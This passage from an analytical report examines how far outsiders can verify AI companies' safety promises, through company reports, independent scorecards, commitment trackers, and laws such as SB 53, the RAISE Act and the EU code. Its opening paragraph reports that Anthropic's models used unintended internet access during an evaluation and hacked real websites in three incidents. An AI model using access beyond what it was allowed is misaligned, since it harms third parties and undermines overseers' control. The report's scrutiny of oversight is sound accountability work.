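However, even a candid company can't report problems it hasn't noticed. In his discussion of the August report, thezvi points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI, so a completely sincere report written before that review could still have left it out.

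The main criticism is that a company can always avoid failure if it sets, changes and grades its own goals. Anthropic promises to "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious simply because it can't carry them out, but outsiders can't check whether that is why a goal changed. A company that lacks the staff to finish two projects on time has to postpone one, and can truthfully call this a change of priorities. The May postponement may well have been the right decision, but outsiders couldn't distinguish it from a failure to deliver.

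In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of safety evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying this would prevent rushed work. The disclosure was honest, the delay was trivial and the reason was plausible, but doubling the interval after missing a deadline was also lenient.

More is at stake when a company changes a threshold for dangerous abilities. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model now meets it only if it could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. TNW reports that in August the company found that its models may significantly help relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. The Roadmap, in a passage that seems to date from February, still describes the concern as models that "could significantly help threat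 actors" build such weapons. The August finding comes much closer to meeting that description than the new threshold.

thezvi accepts that a company should sometimes relax its rules, but wants the bar to be much higher, especially when a decision is pending. He now expects AI companies to change a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act as if a model had crossed it when the danger is obvious. He thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's release decisions have been good so far. But if his prediction is right, a reader of the policy can't tell in advance what the company will do, because that depends on its judgement when the time comes.

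## Outside scorecards and legally required audits of AI companies

Anthropic grades its own safety goals, but several outside groups also score AI companies. These groups choose their own questions and marking schemes, so a company can't move its deadline or reword its target. They can't demand documents, so they still rely mostly on what companies publish or tell them. A few laws now give governments some power to demand documents.

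### Sixteen companies and eight promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models in search of weaknesses, protect model weights, and help outsiders report flaws, but nobody was responsible for checking whether they did.

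*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the wording of the commitments. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, were enough to show that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. Leaks and news reports did not count, so each company controlled the evidence used to score it.

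Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 of them, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people who gave out ones at random about half the time would agree on 50%, so 76% is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the vagueness of the commitments, one of which is simply to protect children.

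The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple bottom with 13%. Averages for the eight commitments also varied widely:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information on risks | 53% |
| Attack own models to find weaknesses | 35% |
| Help address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
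| Help outsiders report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 23% |

The 34% for third-party reporting comes from only two indicators. The first is whether the company has set up bounties, contests or prizes for finding flaws, and the second is whether its existing bug bounty covers AI systems. Across the sixteen companies, 11 of the 32 scores were ones, or 34.4%. Eight companies scored zero on both. One of these, Salesforce, had cited its bug bounty as evidence that it kept the commitment, but the researchers gave it no credit because it had not specified that the bounty covered its AI systems.

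The highest and lowest averages need careful reading. Companies that don't make audio or image models received full marks for labelling such content because they had none to label. The average among the eight companies that do make these models was 84%. Wang and colleagues point out that weight security may also be irrelevant to companies that largely don't develop models, but most companies without documents got zero for that commitment. The study gives the average for weight security as 17% in the abstract and 23% in the results. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which the text lists among the companies with 0% and the detailed table gives 100%. Each commitment has so few indicators that one company can move an average by six percentage points.

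The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The members may well have safer practices, but they are also among the companies that publish the most about their AI models, and this scoring rule would reward publishing more even if their conduct were the same as the other companies'.

### What a zero means

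A score of zero can mean that a company didn't do what it promised, or that it did but didn't publish the evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to tell the public anything. A company could therefore score zero on most of the other seven even if it had kept them.

How much a zero tells us depends on whether a company that had the practice would normally publish it. Let q be the share of companies that have the practice, and s the share of those that publish enough evidence of it. The chance that a company with a zero has the practice anyway is

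q(1 − s) / (q(1 − s) + 1 − q)

Suppose that half of companies have some practice, so q = 0.5. A bug bounty works only if outsiders know about it, so s might be 0.95, and a company that scores zero would have about a 5% chance of running one. Publishing details of a programme to detect spies among staff could help the spies, so s might be only 0.3, and a company that scores zero would have a 41% chance of running one. These inputs are invented, but they show why the 34% for third-party reporting is stronger evidence of missing practices than the lower figure for weight security. Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction. They were surprised by the low scores on bounties, which companies have good reason to advertise, but accept that full openness about security could undermine it.

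A third possibility is that the evidence was public and the researchers missed it. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a human team and an AI agent each searched for public information about six companies on 100 indicators. On average, the agent found relevant information that the humans had overlooked on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that the humans had found on 8. Not every discovery would have changed a score, but a careful team that searches only by hand will probably give some zeros to companies that had published the relevant information.

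### Asking the companies

Scorers can reduce these errors by asking companies directly. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, invites companies to submit reports on how they build and distribute their main AI models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, sends companies a survey for its AI Safety Index.

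| | Transparency Index, 2025 | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that replied | 7 of 23 contacted (30%) | 5 of 9 contacted (56%) |
| Companies scored | 13 | 9 |
| Earlier response | 14 of 19 in 2024 (74%) | 3 of 7 in July 2025 (43%) |
| What scorers did with replies | Judged whether each disclosure met a written standard | Added them to the evidence for a panel of reviewers |

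The two response rates are closer than they look because the Transparency Index contacted many companies that it then left out, such as Apple and Microsoft, which declined. Of the 13 companies it scored, 7 (54%) had replied. But the number of replies did fall, from 14 to 7. One company told the researchers that its team was too busy, and another said that this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell to businesses.

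#### How the Transparency Index uses the replies

A participating company has four weeks, or up to six on request, to respond to all 100 indicators. The researchers compare its responses with written criteria and work with the company to clarify them where needed. The criteria have become stricter. Earlier editions gave a point for a clear description of several of a model's abilities, even if the description was incomplete, while the 2025 edition requires a list of the abilities that the developer specifically aimed to improve in training.

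This check is more demanding than the OECD's, which counted a link as an answer, but it still mainly measures disclosure. If a developer reports how much electricity it used to train a model, the researchers can see that it gave a figure but have no meter reading to compare it with. Developers also earn points on the index for openness, whatever their answers reveal. A developer can earn a point by stating that it doesn't have some information and naming the company that does. A high score is therefore weak evidence of safe conduct.

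In 2025 the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) had all submitted reports, and the three lowest (Mistral, Midjourney and xAI) had not. This doesn't show how much submitting a report raises a score, because companies with more to disclose may be more willing to submit one.

The 2024 edition used the same 100 indicators as the 2023 edition but asked companies for reports for the first time, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and for three companies this information earned about half their points. Some of the companies' earlier zeros evidently meant that they had not disclosed the information.

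The average then fell to 41 in 2025, but the two years' averages aren't directly comparable. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged and wrote 55 new ones, and the set of companies also changed. Individual cases are better evidence of decline. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

#### How the AI Safety Index uses the replies

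The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. No company scored above a C+, which Anthropic received, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C.

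The survey covers matters that companies often don't publish, such as how employees can report concerns and what ties a company has to its outside testers. The institute's staff clearly marked the survey replies in the evidence they gave to reviewers but did not verify the replies. The institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

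Its assessment of whistleblowing policies shows how much a reply can matter. The institute rates each policy on 29 items from 0 to 10 and gives 0 where it has no information:

| Company | Average rating | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | Published policy |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | Survey reply |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | Published policy |
| Meta | 4.7 | Published harassment policy and survey reply |
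| xAI | 1.0 | Survey reply from the previous edition |

Google DeepMind thus matched two companies whose policies are public because it replied to the survey, although it lost points because its policy was hard to find for the people it covers. The Chinese company Z.ai also replied but still averaged 0.0 for whistleblowing. We can't calculate how the replies affected the final grades, because each reviewer decided how much weight to give them.

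Court and press records also showed reviewers how Meta treated people who spoke up, which they could not check from its policy or the survey. An emergency arbitration ruling that Meta had sought barred a former director from promoting her critical memoir or disparaging the company, with fines of $50,000 per breach. Reviewers lowered Meta's grade for this and other cases of suppressed dissent, even though its policy looked reasonable on paper.

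Only OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) had answered the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index survey in July 2025, according to the institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025). Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the higher response since then shows that companies care (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). That may be true of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which have started to answer, but xAI has stopped.

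The five companies that answered in 2026 all ranked above the four that didn't. xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the edition where it stopped answering. It may have lost points for not answering, though reviewers also criticised its safety tests and the sexual images that its chatbot Grok produced. As with the Transparency Index, companies with little to report may be the ones that don't answer.

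A scorer's own views can also affect the grades. Axios notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, complained that the method penalises companies that release their models openly and leave customers to add safety controls. A reader who shares this objection to what the index counts as safe can still use the evidence in the grading sheets, such as the list of what each company has published.

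### A promise can score well and still fail

Suppose one company promises ten useful safety measures and carries out five, while another promises two and carries out both. A scorecard that grades only the companies' documents will rank the first higher because its promises are stronger, even though the second has a better record of keeping its word. Counting only broken promises will reverse the ranking.

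*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the non-profit SaferAI, scores 12 safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a company's published policy on how it will find and control catastrophic risks. The criteria come largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company has an executive in charge of risk.

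Anthropic's framework scored highest with 34%, Cohere's lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers marked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it, and they acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect practice. A company could score 100% even if its staff ignored the framework, or 8% despite having excellent safeguards that it never wrote down.

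A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This is a useful reply to a company that calls stronger promises unrealistic, since a competitor has already made each of them. But it doesn't settle the question, because a company may be unable to carry out a promise it has written down.

Vague promises are also hard to break. In many frameworks, the company says it "may consider" a drastic step such as pausing development, or will act "as appropriate". A company that briefly considers a pause and then carries on has kept its promise. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better suited to helping companies improve their own risk management than to helping outsiders hold them to account.

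A score for a document also goes out of date when the document changes. The 34% is a score for the policy that Anthropic replaced with version 3.0 two months after the study came out in December 2025. METR's *Published company policies*, which lists such documents with their earlier versions, shows that version 3.4 had followed by the summer.

There is much less evidence on whether companies fulfil their commitments. The Future of Life Institute records, based on Anthropic's survey reply, that Anthropic has "substantially implemented" its framework, meaning that most of the policies and safeguards described in it are in operation. The White House study tried to score fulfilment, but it relied on companies' own documents. In both sources, the evidence that a company kept a promise usually comes from the company itself.

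These scorecards aren't fully independent of each other either. The Future of Life Institute's assessment of frameworks uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence. If both rank Anthropic's framework first, those aren't two separate findings, although the institute's reviewers did their own grading.

### Who still tracks the Seoul commitments

Most of the frameworks exist because of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies promised to publish a framework for severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies had signed by then.

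The official record, the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), was last updated on 7 February 2025, around the deadline, to add signatories. It lists who made the commitments but not whether they kept them.

The Midas Project (2025), which runs a Seoul Commitment Tracker, announced less than two weeks after the deadline that most of the original signatories had not met every part of the promise. That finding dates from February 2025 and shouldn't be treated as current. An early list by METR, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, is also out of date. It includes Nvidia among the signatories without a framework, but Nvidia has since published one.

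In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR later counted 12 companies with published frameworks. All 12 are among the 20 signatories, so coverage is 60%. The other eight include Mistral, Samsung and IBM. Samsung published a framework about AI on its devices, and IBM summarised its existing practices, but METR counted neither as a framework for severe risks.

Three trackers were still current in the summer of 2026:

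- METR's list of published policies includes Anthropic's version from July. It collects documents without grading them.
- SaferAI last updated its ratings of frameworks in July, according to the Future of Life Institute. These grade the promises.
- The institute's own index, also from July, covers seven of the signatories. Five of those had published a framework, and Mistral and Z.ai had not.

Two trackers that the institute had relied on, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, had not changed since September 2025. Both were projects of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman. The people tracking a voluntary promise, which has no end date, may run out of time or money, and an outdated page can look just like a current one.

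The surviving trackers do different jobs, and none regularly tests whether all 20 signatories do what their frameworks promise. The record is therefore best maintained on the points that are easiest to check, which are whether a document exists and what it contains.

### What the law adds

Legislatures, unlike scorecard publishers, can make silence illegal, require reports on matters that companies would rather keep private, and punish false statements. California, New York and the European Union have each done some of this, in different ways.

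| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of very large models; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Large developers of the most advanced models | Signatories whose models pose "systemic" risks |
| To whom | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | The public and the state | The EU's AI Office |
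| How often | A framework, reviewed yearly; a report with each new model; risk summaries on internal use, normally every three months | Serious incidents within 72 hours | A report with each new model; a yearly assessment of the framework |
| What is public | The framework and model reports, with redactions | Information on safety practices | Summaries, where needed to manage the risks |
| Who audits | No compulsory audit | No compulsory audit | Independent evaluators test models, with exceptions |

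SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), though WXXI News reports that developers must register from November 2026.

The EU's code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is legally binding. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, though models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. A company can sign the code to help show that it meets these duties, or show this another way. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral as signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

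#### Punishing false statements

Under SB 53, the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and prohibits large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. Both rules exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

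These rules raise F, the loss from being caught, in the deterrence condition from the pollution audits (p × d × F ≥ G), though perhaps not by much. The fine is capped at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face these duties. If a false statement brings in $5 million, the fine alone can't deter it even when exposure is certain. The trouble and embarrassment of a lawsuit may well deter a company more than the fine. The AI Act allows larger fines, up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

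SB 53 also affects d, the chance of detecting a falsehood, by protecting certain employees who report serious dangers or breaches of the law. This matters most for claims that only staff can contradict, such as whether a company had sufficient safeguards before it released a model. Compulsory incident reports might help too. If a company tells the state about an accident that it had called impossible in its published report, an official can compare the two.

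The public often can't make that comparison. California exempts incident reports and the summaries on internal use from its public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised yearly summary of incidents. Under the EU code, the full reports go to the AI Office. The officials who read them may learn far more than anyone who compiles a scorecard, but a reader checking a company's claims gets only what the officials or the company publish.

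Deadlines for reporting incidents are short. Developers have 15 days in California, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. As with other event-triggered reports, a lack of reports may only mean that a company failed to notice or report an incident. The hacking incidents that Anthropic found only in a later review wouldn't have come out any sooner under a deadline that starts with discovery.

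#### Illinois and the first compulsory audits

Illinois's SB 315 goes further than SB 53 and the RAISE Act by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. The Future of Life Institute lists all three state laws as in force or due to take effect. Until the Illinois audits begin, outside reviews such as METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports remain largely voluntary in the United States.

For every company that must have an annual audit, p, the chance of a check, is 1. The audit's value then depends on which records the auditor can open, as with embedded evaluators.

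A framework's wording limits what even a thorough auditor can check. If a company has promised to test every model before release for its ability to help with biological weapons, the auditor can look for the dates of the tests, but if the promise is only to take "appropriate" steps, the auditor may only be able to confirm that the company took some. The low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave to frameworks therefore suggest that audits will be limited in what they can find, as long as auditors judge companies against the companies' own frameworks.

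Who chooses and pays the auditor will also matter. A public registry of auditors, such as California's, can help people identify who does this work, but being listed doesn't guarantee an honest audit. Pollution auditors in Gujarat had to renew their certification every two years, but when the plants they audited chose and paid them, many still reported dirty plants as clean.

#### The White House accord of 2026

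Some companies have also promised audits that no law requires. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

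Five of the six companies had also signed the 2023 White House commitments. Wang and colleagues gave those five an average score of 71%, compared with 53% for all signatories, but again relied only on what the companies had published. The new promise should be easier to check than most of the old ones, because an outsider can ask each company to name its auditor and publish the auditor's report. A refusal would be much harder to explain than silence about safeguards against spies on the staff.
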